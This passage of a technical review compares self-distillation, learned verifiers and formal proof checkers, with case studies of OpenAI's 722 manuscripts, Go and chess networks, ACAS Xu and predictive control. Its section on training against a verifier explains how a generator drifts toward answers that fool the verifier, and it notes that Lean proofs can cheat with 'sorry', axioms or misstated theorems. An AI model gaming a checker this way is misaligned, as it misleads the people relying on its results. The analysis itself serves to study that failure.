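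*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from the same group, explains why voicing doubt could matter. Whatever a model writes goes back in as input, so writing "is that correct?" can change what it does next. The researchers cut off failed attempts by two models at various points, added a short expression of doubt, and let the models continue. About 15% of the attempts then reached the right answer, although the cue didn't identify any error. Near the end of an attempt, continuing without the cue almost never led to the right answer.

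The researchers added the cue only to failed attempts, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers the cue would spoil. Unprompted doubts are also a poor guide to errors. In four reasoning models, only about 24% of the corrections that began without a visible mistake came when the reasoning was actually wrong. Doubting is still a useful habit for a model working alone, since a needless recheck only takes extra time if the model keeps its correct answer. But it can't serve as a checker, because the absence of doubt gives no assurance that the reasoning is right.

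### Whether the solution itself helps

A student may improve after self-distillation for reasons other than the solution its teacher saw. Most of these experiments use Qwen3, a family of open models that can write a long passage of reasoning before answering ("thinking mode") or answer directly. Researchers often pair a teacher in thinking mode with a student that answers directly, so the student might be learning to reason at length, which it could learn even if the teacher had no solution.

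Qiu and Agarwal separated these advantages in three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. They first confirmed that the teacher can use a solution. They retested the 4-billion-parameter model on 44 problems it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts. With the problem alone, 1.14% of its new attempts were correct, compared with 1.70% when it also saw a solution to a different problem and 64.20% when it saw the right solution. Some of this improvement was copying. In a blind audit, a third of the confirmed improvements closely reproduced the solution, and fewer than half contained a complete derivation of the model's own.

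A teacher with the solution was also better at rescuing an attempt after an error, but it was bad at noticing the error. Qiu and Agarwal cut 200 attempts per model at two points, before and after a mistake that two other language models had identified, and asked the teacher whether the work so far was correct. Teachers with the solution flagged only 13.0% to 25.5% of the passages that contained the mistake, and the two larger teachers did worse with the solution than without it. Formatting explains part of the failure, because 3% to 21% of responses gave no readable verdict and the researchers counted these as wrong. Even so, a teacher could evidently rescue an attempt without finding the error, by solving the problem again from the solution.

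The training loss uses the teacher's token probabilities, not its stated verdicts, so it could in principle carry a signal that the verdicts lack. Qiu and Agarwal tested this too, by checking whether the teacher disagreed more with wrong attempts than with right ones. In most settings, the disagreement separated the two little better than chance.

The researchers then compared students whose teachers saw a solution with students whose teachers didn't, keeping everything else the same. When a thinking teacher trained students that answered directly, the students whose teachers saw no solution finished ahead by 1.4, 15.2 and 8.6 percentage points at the three sizes. The 1.4-point difference could be chance. Early in training, the students whose teachers saw a solution had led by one to two points. When the researchers tested the same students in thinking mode, the differences were small and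 mixed.

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues found much the same with the 8-billion-parameter model in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (2026). Before training, the model averaged 19.3% on three mathematics contests when it answered directly. The researchers tried three hints with each kind of teacher.

| Teacher's hint | Student's score, thinking teacher | Student's score, teacher that answers directly |
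|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| No solution | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| Another problem's solution | 33.2% | 19.1% |

The results depended heavily on the thinking mode and hardly at all on the relevance of the solution. Many of the improved students had also learned to think in a mode meant for direct answers, and they wrote the marker that closes a thinking passage even though no such passage had been opened.

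A worked solution is hard to compare with a tool's output because it contains much more information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) varied how much information the teacher saw. For each of 5,319 problems, they prepared six hints that gave the same answer, ranging from the answer alone (about 13 tokens) to a full record of the reasoning (about 4,900). A 1.7-billion-parameter student whose thinking teacher saw no hint improved by 1.8 points on similar problems. The student improved by 2.4 points when the teacher saw either the answer alone or the full record, and by 1.7 points when it saw a wrong answer taken from another problem. A polished solution produced the largest improvement, 3.1 points, but its advantage over no hint was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six hints.

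### Narrow domains and better hints

The original papers reported improvements. OPSD raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025 from 36.7% to 43.9%, though Robert and Qader point out that 43.9% was the best score during training and the final score was 41.1%. On a test as short as AIME, two runs of the same model with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points. The improvement is probably not just luck, since Adhinarta and colleagues found a gain of 7.4 points for the same model across three contests. But they also got a gain of 6.1 points from a teacher that answered directly, and they found that the correct solution was seldom the best hint.

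SDPO's early success in coding is closer to the case of an interpreter, because its teacher sees the results of real test runs. The original experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, holding back only some of the tests for each. Adhinarta and colleagues split the problems into two sets and trained on one. On the training problems, the 8-billion-parameter model improved by 23.1 points on the tests used in training and by 18.4 on other tests. On new problems it got 2.5 points worse, while GRPO improved it by 3.7. Two other models showed the same pattern, with losses of 0.5 and 9.9 points on new problems. The students had learned to write correct programs for the problems they practised on, but this didn't carry over to new ones.

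SDPO also succeeded in chemistry, where it raised accuracy from 41.3% to 77.7% in Adhinarta's experiment, compared with 68.9% for GRPO. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the narrowness of the test, whose 2,400 questions cover only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights. A student tested on the same six types it trained on may have little need for doubt. In their own mathematics experiments, self-distillation learned quickly from up to 128 problems, but with 512 it did worse than GRPO on the training problems. Its results on unfamiliar contests were worst when it had trained on the fewest problems.

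The chemistry student's accuracy fell from 59.0% to 36.0% on materials science and from 59.2% to 46.6% on physics, while the GRPO student improved slightly on both. The gain in chemistry might be worth this loss for a product that only answers the six types of chemistry question, although more than one in five of the student's answers to those questions were still wrong.

*Purified OPSD*, a 2026 method by Shen and colleagues, is meant to keep only the useful part of the hint. It discounts the part of the teacher's prediction that comes from the solution alone and keeps the target close to what the original model would predict without it. Qiu and Agarwal tested it with both teacher and student in thinking mode. Without the solution, the teacher would start out identical to the student and have nothing to teach, so this is a strict test of the solution's value. After 100 training steps, the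 purified version was 0.7 to 1.9 points above the original models, while ordinary OPSD was 1.9 to 3.6 points below them. So a student can learn something from a teacher that sees the solution when the training target suits the student, though the gain was small.

*MASS* (Liu, Delafrooz Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) instead hides random parts of the solution, shows the teacher several versions with different parts missing, and averages its predictions. In effect, this does some of the averaging before the student has to, so the target depends less on one route to the answer. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average on three contests from 61.2% to 67.7%, compared with 62.7% for ordinary OPSD. The student also kept writing longer responses with more uncertainty words. This fits Kim's explanation, but *MASS* changes several parts of the loss at once, and its main comparison doesn't include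 a teacher without a solution. We therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from the masked solution.

### From worked solutions to checkers

Like a checker's output, a worked solution brings reliable information into training that the student will lack later. It reveals more than a calculator, which returns one number for one operation, because it shows how to reach the answer from start to finish. It is also fixed before the student writes anything, while a proof checker responds to the step just written. The teacher therefore has to apply the solution to the student's attempt. A sound proof checker would reject every invalid step in a formal proof, but in Qiu and Agarwal's error test, teachers with a correct solution in front of them failed to flag between 74.5% and 87.0% of the faulty passages.

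The solutions in these studies were also checked less strictly than a proof checker would check them. Qiu and Agarwal had a language model confirm that the worked solutions were valid. Kim and colleagues trained on responses with correct final answers, which doesn't guarantee that each step of the reasoning was correct.

Zhang's answer-only hint most resembles a calculator's output. Training with it scored about 0.6 points higher than training without a hint, a difference that could be chance. SDPO's test feedback most resembles an interpreter's output, but it was given together with a successful program, so we can't tell from the coding results what the feedback alone would have taught. None of these experiments gave the teacher a sound verdict on every step of the student's attempt.

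Kim's two sets of 800 responses show, for one model, that correct training data can make a student much less accurate when the teacher that wrote it had information the student lacks. A filter that accepts only correct answers would have passed both sets. The penalty experiment also shows that discouraging words of doubt can lower accuracy. It doesn't show that the student had stopped doing useful checks, because a model can write "wait" without changing anything, or recheck a sum without saying so.

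Teaching corrections directly has had little success so far. Qiu and Agarwal trained students on verified corrections that began just after an error, and the students became better at predicting such corrections. But when these students had to continue from an error on their own, they did worse than students given ordinary OPSD training. The test had only 20 to 25 questions per model, and the original models already got about 90% of them right, so there was little room to improve.

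To test the checking habit directly, researchers could show the teacher a calculator's result for every sum in the student's attempt, and train a second student whose teacher saw no results. They could then plant wrong sums in new attempts and count how many each student finds and corrects, and how many correct sums it wrongly changes.

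## Experiments: replacing a proof checker with a learned verifier

Developers can also use a proof checker's verdicts to train a learned verifier, a model that judges arguments instead of solving problems. A learned verifier can read ordinary English, so it can assess arguments that nobody has translated into a formal language. But its verdicts are predictions, so it may accept a wrong step that looks right.

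### Turning formal verdicts into labels

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle use large search procedures to find proofs and a small program, the *kernel*, to check them. The kernel applies a short list of fixed rules. One rule permits deriving "Y" from "X → Y" and "X". Given the premises A → B, B → C and A, the kernel accepts B, because A → B and A fit the rule. If the next step derives C from B and A → B, the kernel rejects it, because the rule requires an implication that starts with B. C follows from the premises, but not from the two statements this step cites. A bug in the search procedures can make the tool miss a proof, but it can't get an invalid step accepted as long as the kernel is correct.

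*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FoVer, a method that uses formal tools to label training data for a process reward model (PRM), a learned verifier that scores each step of a solution. Language models write formal solutions, some containing mistakes, and a tool marks every step as correct or incorrect.

For logic problems the tool is Z3, an automatic solver. Z3 takes the statements a step cites, adds the negation of the step's conclusion, and checks whether they can all be true together. For the faulty step above they can, with A and B true and C false, so the step is invalid. Z3 lacks the small kernel described above, so its labels depend on a larger body of code. For word problems the tool is Isabelle. It normally stops at the first error, so Kamoi and colleagues run it once per step, replacing the justification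 for every other step with "sorry", a keyword that makes Isabelle accept a statement without proof.

These labels are accurate only about whether a step follows from the formal premises. In one of the paper's examples, the premises imply that a person called Simon is 57 + (2010 − 2022 + 2005) years old. This formal problem is nonsense, but Isabelle labelled two steps of the solution correctly. It accepted the step that wrote down the expression and rejected the next step, which replaced the bracket with 83 instead of 1993.

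A proof can also be invalid even though each step is valid, because the tools judge each step on the assumption that the others are right. A solution could assume its conclusion, derive the conclusion from that assumption, and pass at every step. A kernel that checks the whole proof tracks open assumptions and would reject this solution. Kamoi and colleagues left out logic problems that involve such assumptions.

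Their training set has 40,000 steps, half from logic and half from grade-school word problems, and half of the steps are wrong. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, to write "correct" or "incorrect" after each step. If y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the probability the model gives to "correct", training minimizes

L = −Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ].

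The verifier then uses r as its score for a step.

### Better judgement on ordinary reasoning

Kamoi and colleagues trained their verifiers on formal text and tested them mostly on English. One test was ProcessBench, a set of solutions to math problems in which people have marked the first error. They report *AUROC*, the chance that the verifier scores a randomly chosen right step above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Llama's AUROC was 67.4% when it was asked to judge without the training and 77.3% with it. Qwen's rose from 75.9% to 85.8%.

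They also used the verifiers to choose among answers. For each problem, a model wrote seven solutions. The verifier scored each solution by its weakest step, and the highest-scoring solution became the answer.

| Accuracy of the chosen answer | Llama, untrained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic in English (2 tests) | 48.9% | 50.6% | 54.2% | 56.6% |
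| Mathematics (4 tests) | 53.0% | 54.7% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (2 tests) | 47.8% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| General knowledge without mathematics (1 test) | 56.8% | 54.8% | 58.0% | 60.4% |
| Schedules, tracking objects, sorting words (3 tests) | 74.0% | 80.0% | 69.7% | 70.7% |

Four of these ten changes are statistically significant: both changes in mathematics, and Llama's gains in sentence inference and in the last row. The evidence that formal labels help on quite different tasks therefore comes mainly from Llama. With Qwen3 4B, a newer and stronger model, the average on five tests rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%, and accuracy on GSM8K fell. In mathematics, the ten-point gain in spotting errors raised accuracy by less than two points. Choosing better among the seven solutions can help only when they include both right and wrong ones.

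Formal training data helped here, although Jung and colleagues found that raw execution traces badly damaged a model's general reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because a verifier writes the same one-word verdict whatever the format of the input, so formal training doesn't teach it to answer in an unsuitable style.

The trained verifier is still not sound. Kamoi and colleagues report no false-accept rate, and it can't be derived from AUROC alone because it depends on the score threshold the user chooses. It can be estimated roughly if we assume that the scores of right and wrong steps follow normal distributions of equal width. A verifier with an AUROC of 85.8%, set to accept 95% of right steps, would then accept about 55% of wrong ones, compared with about 74% for the untrained model. To cut false accepts to 1%, the trained verifier would have to reject nearly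 four fifths of the right steps. The real distributions surely have other shapes, but a verifier can improve greatly in AUROC and still be much less reliable than a proof checker.

The training also made the verifier stricter, which didn't always help. One solution rounded 5.444… to 5.44 on the way to finding a whole number. The trained Llama verifier scored this step 0.68, while the untrained one gave it 1.00. Another solution claimed that Sarah was free from 11am to 2pm, although a colleague had seen her at the office then. The trained verifier scored this faulty step 0.06, while the untrained one gave it 0.94.

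### A generalization bound for learned verifiers

Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain mathematically why a verifier trained on formal labels should work on other tasks. Their main theorem gives an upper limit for the verifier's average loss on new tasks:

R(new) ≤ R(train) + Δ + D + 2D·Lip + √[(KL + log(4√m/δ)) / 2m] + 2ℜ.

R(train) is the average loss on m training steps, and Δ is the share of those steps that the formal tool labels wrongly. D, the *total variation distance*, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to the same set of steps. Lip measures how sharply the verifier's score can change between similar inputs. KL measures how far training moved the verifier from a prior, which is a distribution over verifiers chosen without looking at the data. δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. ℜ, the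 *Rademacher complexity*, measures how well networks of this type can fit random labels.

The theorem assumes that the loss lies between 0 and 1, that the training steps are independent random draws, and that the formal tool's verdict changes smoothly with a numerical representation of the step. Independence is doubtful when several steps come from one solution. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that a given step has the same correct label in training and in use. For example, the step "So x = 5" can be right in one problem and wrong in another. If D compares steps without their problems, it can be zero even when every label differs between training and use.

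The bound is useless for FoVer. FoVer's training steps are in formal notation and its test steps are in English, so the set of all steps in formal notation has probability 1 in training and close to 0 in the test. This makes D close to 1, and the theorem rules out nothing because a loss between 0 and 1 can never exceed 1 anyway. The last term, 2ℜ, leads to the same result, since a network with 8 billion parameters could almost certainly memorize random labels for 40,000 steps, and for such a network ℜ is about ½.

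Rahman and Alsharari report bounds that are on average about 1.9 times the measured error, and describe them as tight. Their figures contradict the theorem, in which the bound is D plus terms that can't be negative, so it can't be smaller than D. They report a bound of 0.235 for D = 0.25 and 0.252 for D = 0.30. In their sensitivity analysis, they also mention adjustable weights on the D and Lip terms, but the theorem has no such weights, and shrinking a term invalidates the proof.

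The paper also makes a mistake in how it chooses among several solutions. It defines the verifier's score as the probability that a step is *incorrect*, then selects the solution with the highest total score, which would favour the solution with the most apparent errors. Correcting the definitions and figures would still leave a bound only on average loss. Even the lowest value in the paper's tables, 0.152 with perfect labels, would permit a substantial average loss and wouldn't show which verdicts to distrust.

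### What selection does to a false-accept rate

Suppose a learned verifier accepts every right answer and only 1% of wrong ones, which is far better than the rough estimate for FoVer. If w is the share of candidates that are wrong and f the false-accept rate, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

wf / (1 − w + wf).

With 20% of candidates wrong, this is 0.002 / 0.802, or about 0.25%. That is 80 times lower than with no verifier, and could be acceptable for many products. But the result depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

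| Wrong candidates per 1,000 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |
| 800 | 200 | 8 | 3.8% |
| 990 | 10 | about 10 | about 50% |

The verifier is the same in every row. Half the answers it accepts are wrong on questions the model can rarely answer correctly, which are the questions people most want checked.

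Retrying makes a learned verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer. If a model can't solve a problem and the system keeps generating answers until the verifier accepts one, each wrong attempt has a 1% chance of passing. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A sound checker would reject all 100, and the system would return no answer.

### Training against the verifier

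A developer may also reward the generator, the model that writes the answers, whenever the verifier accepts an answer. The 1% figure then stops being reliable, because it applies to the wrong answers the generator wrote before this training. The training reduces the mistakes that the verifier rejects but not the ones it accepts.

Suppose the generator improves from 80% right to 90%, but 20% of its remaining mistakes now pass the verifier. Out of 1,000 candidates, the verifier accepts 900 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 2.2% of accepted answers are wrong, nearly nine times the original share. The developer sees a better generator and a higher acceptance rate, and would need an independent check to discover that a larger share of accepted answers is wrong.

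This can happen without anything resembling deceit, because a learned verifier gives graded scores and a right answer can lose points for style, as the rounded 5.44 did. Suppose right answers score 0.9 on average, wrong answers that fool the verifier score 1.0, and each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer in proportion to its score. The ratio of fooling answers to right ones then grows by a ninth per round. In the example with 20% wrong candidates, the ratio starts at 1 to 400, and the two are equally common after about 57 rounds. Real training is less regular, but a small bias in the scores can have a large effect if the generator trains on it for long enough. A trick may also work on many questions, while a correct solution usually has to be found afresh for each one.

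*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. It trains a verifier to grade proofs, uses the grades to reward a generator, and also rewards the generator for finding and fixing faults in its own proofs before submitting them. As the generator improves, the method uses more computation to grade new, difficult proofs and retrains the verifier on the results. This should make the false-accept rate drift less than it would with a fixed verifier. But a language model also does the new grading, so a proof with a fault it can't recognize is mislabeled in the verifier's training data.

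### Proofs that still go to the kernel

A generator that writes its proofs in Lean can train against the kernel and, once deployed, have the kernel check each finished proof. If the kernel and the axioms are sound, the false-accept rate is then zero for every generator, even if training has made its mistakes more persuasive. The same holds after the generator is distilled into a smaller model, though that model may find fewer proofs.

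A model can still exploit a flaw in the specification during training. If someone has stated a theorem wrongly and the wrong version is easier to prove, the model earns its reward by proving that version. Lean also lets users skip parts of a proof with the "sorry" keyword and add their own axioms, so an auditor has to check that a finished proof doesn't rely on "sorry" or an unwanted axiom.

Several companies build systems of this kind. Axiom Math's Axiom Prover ranked first on a public leaderboard of hard formal problems run by Lean, with 264 solved. Readers can rerun the published proofs without knowing how the company trained its model.

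A model can write informal proofs about subjects whose basic definitions nobody has yet entered into Lean, and mathematicians can read them without learning a formal language. But the reader has to check them. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such problems is hard to establish without expert review.

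### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has since released both kinds of output. On 1 August 2026 it published ten mathematical results, each with a formal proof that a machine can recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a much larger collection of new results from an unreleased model. The collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). That makes roughly 156 main results with a formal proof and 216 without.

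OpenAI warned that some of the unformalized results could contain errors, and the first errors emerged within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another fourteen. A learned verifier or a tired referee might accept a step that needs the wrong sign, but a proof checker's kernel would reject it.

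Seventeen changes among 722 manuscripts is about 2.4%, but this isn't an error rate, because some of the revisions only clarified hypotheses or corrected a citation, and hardly anyone had had time to read the other manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only one that Lean had checked, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the proofs to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof.

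The share of published results that are false also depends on the number of failed attempts. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If a developer's model produced valid proofs for 300 of 4,000 problems and plausible but wrong ones for the other 3,700, a learned verifier with a 1% false-accept rate would pass 37 wrong proofs. If the developer published everything that passed, 11% of the published results would be false. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's selection may have been much stricter. Still, the example supports Sutherland's request that the company also publish the problems its model failed to solve, since nobody can estimate w without them.

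Formalizing everything first would have delayed the release, but perhaps by less than expected. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI reported that its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, took 88 hours to find and 17 to formalize and verify. One case is a poor basis for an estimate, and some fields would need far more groundwork in Lean. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first.

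Those manuscripts also need some human checking. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The kernel checks the proofs of the formalized results, so a mathematician needs to read only the 156 or so statements and the definitions they use. Somebody has to read the proofs for the other 216.

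## Precedents in game search and control engineering

Engineers trained neural networks to replace slower procedures in board games, an aircraft collision-avoidance prototype and industrial controllers before anyone trained language models to answer without their tools. The original procedures offered very different guarantees, so what was lost by replacing them also varied.

### Game search

AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Its training resembles Christiano's scheme, with tree search as the amplification step. Given a position s, a network with weights θ computes

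(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p gives a probability for each possible move and v estimates who will win. Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches one the search hasn't examined yet. The network evaluates that position, and the result updates the average value of the moves that led to it. The search prefers moves with a high average or a high p, but also tries moves it has rarely visited. The visit counts at the end give a new set of move probabilities π, which usually favours better moves than p does.

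The program plays out the game using π and records the result z as +1 or −1. Training then minimizes

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term trains the network to predict the winner, and the second to predict in one pass what the search chose. The improved network then guides the next search. In this sense, as DeepMind (2017) put it, AlphaGo Zero "becomes its own teacher". It beat the published champion-defeating version of AlphaGo by 100 games to 0.

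*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, which introduced AlphaGo Zero, reports the program's strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185 with search and 3,055 with the network alone. The Elo formula implies that a player 2,130 points behind wins about one game in 200,000, although nobody tests a gap that large directly. The network had still learned a great deal, since its rating without search was close to the 3,144 of an earlier AlphaGo that used search and beat the European champion in 2015.

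Search made AlphaGo Zero's network play better but never guaranteed that its moves were best, so the network lost strength without search but no guarantee. A program can apply the rules of Go exactly, so it can determine which moves are legal and who has won a finished game. If it followed every line of play to the end, it could also prove which move was best, but there are far too many lines. AlphaGo Zero's search examined a tiny fraction of them and relied on the network's own estimate v for most of the positions where it stopped.

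Later networks needed search much less. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess engine that relies on search, scores moves. Stockfish scored every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million online games. This produced about 15 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on one machine, or about a twentieth of a second per score. Without any search, the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2,895 against people on the chess site Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

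*Stop Regressing* (2024) reports a further improvement from changing only the training target. The network predicts which of many small ranges a rating falls in, and the new target spreads some of the probability to neighbouring ranges. The original network had already done better on chess puzzles than AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, playing without search. With the new target, it closed the gap to AlphaZero running 400 simulations per move.

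A network can become strong without copying a search engine. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) optimizes for playing strength instead. In one example, the network finds the only drawing move and correctly evaluates the position as a draw. The defender has a fortress, a set-up that the stronger side can't break into. Later research on play without search includes *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), whose network learned from Stockfish 17, and *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026).

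Ratings and puzzle scores are averages, and an opponent who looks for a network's mistakes can do far better against it than those averages would lead you to expect. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), researchers trained an attacker against KataGo, a very strong open Go program. The attacker took 0.13% as much computation to train as KataGo's latest network, and won 99.9% of its games against that network playing without search. Even amateurs can beat the attacker. It beats KataGo by leading it to pass too early, which ends the game while the attacker is ahead under the scoring rules in use.

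A little search gave KataGo some protection, but much less against an attacker that simulated that search. When KataGo examined 8 positions per move, the attacker won 15% of games if its own search modelled KataGo as playing without search, and 88% if it simulated KataGo's search as well. A different attack in the same paper won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to play at a superhuman level. This attack exploits groups of stones that form a ring, which KataGo evaluates poorly.

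Search relies on the same network to evaluate positions, so it didn't prevent these losses. If the network misjudges every position along a line of play, a search that stops before the end of the game will misjudge the line too. An exact check would have stopped the early-pass attack, since a program can count the score by the rules before it passes and play on if it is behind. Nobody has a comparable check for an ordinary move in the middle of a game.

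### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems for preventing mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it either advises a left or right turn, at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, or reports no conflict. The designers of an early prototype computed these advisories in advance by *dynamic programming*. This method works backwards from possible outcomes to find the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation, given a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. They stored the results in a large lookup table.

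The table's advisories therefore minimised expected cost under the model, to within the precision of the table's grid. That doesn't rule out a collision in every encounter, and no table could rule one out against a faster intruder that deliberately steers towards the aircraft.

To save memory, researchers trained 45 neural networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons, to imitate the table, reducing the table's size by a factor of about 1,000. The system picks a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The networks became a standard test for verification methods, but most verification work on them proved properties of a single output, such as that the network outputs a turn advisory when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A system that satisfies such a property can still cause a collision, because each turn changes the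 inputs for the next advisory.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop of networks and aircraft. They assumed conditions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory exactly and at once, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. A real system would also face noise, delays and manoeuvring intruders, so it should at least be safe under the easier conditions.

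Their method works backward from near collisions. They took all the states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart and divided them into about 1.27 million small sets. For each set, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advisory that led there, and repeated the step. If this reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, they had found a path from a normal start to a near collision.

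To keep the number of cases finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks. Rounding could create false failures, so they replayed each failing path on the original networks without rounding, and rounded more finely when the path turned out to be safe. The search usually found a real failure within a minute, and they describe four in detail.

| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed | What happened |
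|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The networks ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the slow aircraft couldn't get clear |
| 114 | 1,100 | The networks turned the aircraft back into the path of an intruder that would have missed it |
| 964 | 1,198 | The networks kept ordering a right turn in the last few seconds, when stopping the turn would apparently have avoided the collision |
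| 111 | 390 | The advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn shortly before the collision |

The second failure is the most worrying, because the safety system caused it. The intruder started 61,462 feet away, behind the aircraft and at the same altitude, and the aircraft was already clear of its path. When the distance was about 54,500 feet, the networks commanded a right turn and kept the aircraft turning for the remaining 54 seconds. The two aircraft ended up 254 feet apart. Based on their starting positions and speeds, they would have passed about 4,300 feet apart if both had flown straight.

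Bak and Tran tested only the networks, so their results don't show that the table was safe in the same encounters or that compression caused the failures. In the first failure, the system reacted as soon as it could, and Bak and Tran suggest extending its range. A table with the same range might have failed too. In the fourth, the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees as the intruder passed directly behind, although its position had barely changed. Bak and Tran think this jump in the networks' input probably led to the collision. In a table, the two ends of that scale can be treated as neighbours, so compression is a more likely cause of this failure. Running the table through the same encounters would show whether it also fails.

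Random testing would have missed many of these failures. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude and another 150 million in which the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other. About one in 88,000 of the first group ended in a near collision, and about one in 21 million of the second. In the second group, the networks never failed when their own aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, yet the backward search found a failure at 964 feet per second. Developers often judge such systems by comparing how many near collisions occur with and without the system across many simulations. A system can do well on this measure even if it causes some new collisions.

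Bak and Tran recovered part of the safety guarantee. They proved that the version with rounded inputs is safe if its own aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, less than a fifth of the intended speed range. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. Rounding made this possible because it leaves a finite number of inputs, so the networks again behave like a large lookup table that a program can check entry by entry. The proof doesn't cover the networks without rounding, and it depends on the same favourable assumptions about sensors, pilots and intruders.

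### Predictive control

*Model predictive control* runs chemical plants, robots and other machines by repeatedly planning a short way ahead. At each step the controller measures the current state x₀ and looks for a sequence of N actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} that solves

minimize Σₖ ℓ(xₖ, uₖ) + V(x_N), subject to xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ).

Here f is a model of the machine, ℓ is the penalty for each step and V is the penalty for the final state. Every state and action must also stay within its limits, such as a maximum temperature or the position of a wall. The last state, x_N, must lie in a region near the target where a simple backup controller is known to keep the machine within its limits. The controller carries out only the first action, then measures the state again and makes a new plan.

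If the model is accurate and the first problem has a solution, the machine never exceeds its limits, because the controller can always build a safe plan from the previous one. It drops the action it has just carried out and adds one from the backup controller at the end. The next problem therefore has a solution, and the same argument applies at every later step.

Solving this problem can take longer than the time available. Engineers therefore solve it in advance for many states and train a network to give the optimizer's action directly. The review *Neural Networks for Fast Optimisation in Model Predictive Control* (Gonzalez Arango, Asadi and colleagues, 2023) notes that the guarantees are then lost unless the method is designed to preserve them. The optimizer rejects any plan that breaks a limit, while the network only gives an action close to the optimizer's. The best action often takes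 the machine right up to a limit, as when a drone flies as close to a wall as allowed. A small error away from the limit then only reduces efficiency slightly, but a small error toward it breaks the limit.

One repair makes the original controller tolerate errors before any network learns from it. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, tightened the limits in the planning problem so that the real limits would still hold if every action were wrong by up to η. The network then inherits the guarantee wherever

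‖π_network(x) − π_optimizer(x)‖ ≤ η,

where π stands for the action each of them gives in state x. Their example was a simulated chemical reactor with two state variables, concentration and temperature, and one action, the coolant flow. They set η at 0.0051 on a flow scale from 0 to 2, or about a quarter of one percent of the range. That left the network enough room for error to be trainable. An earlier method of tightening the limits would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could achieve.

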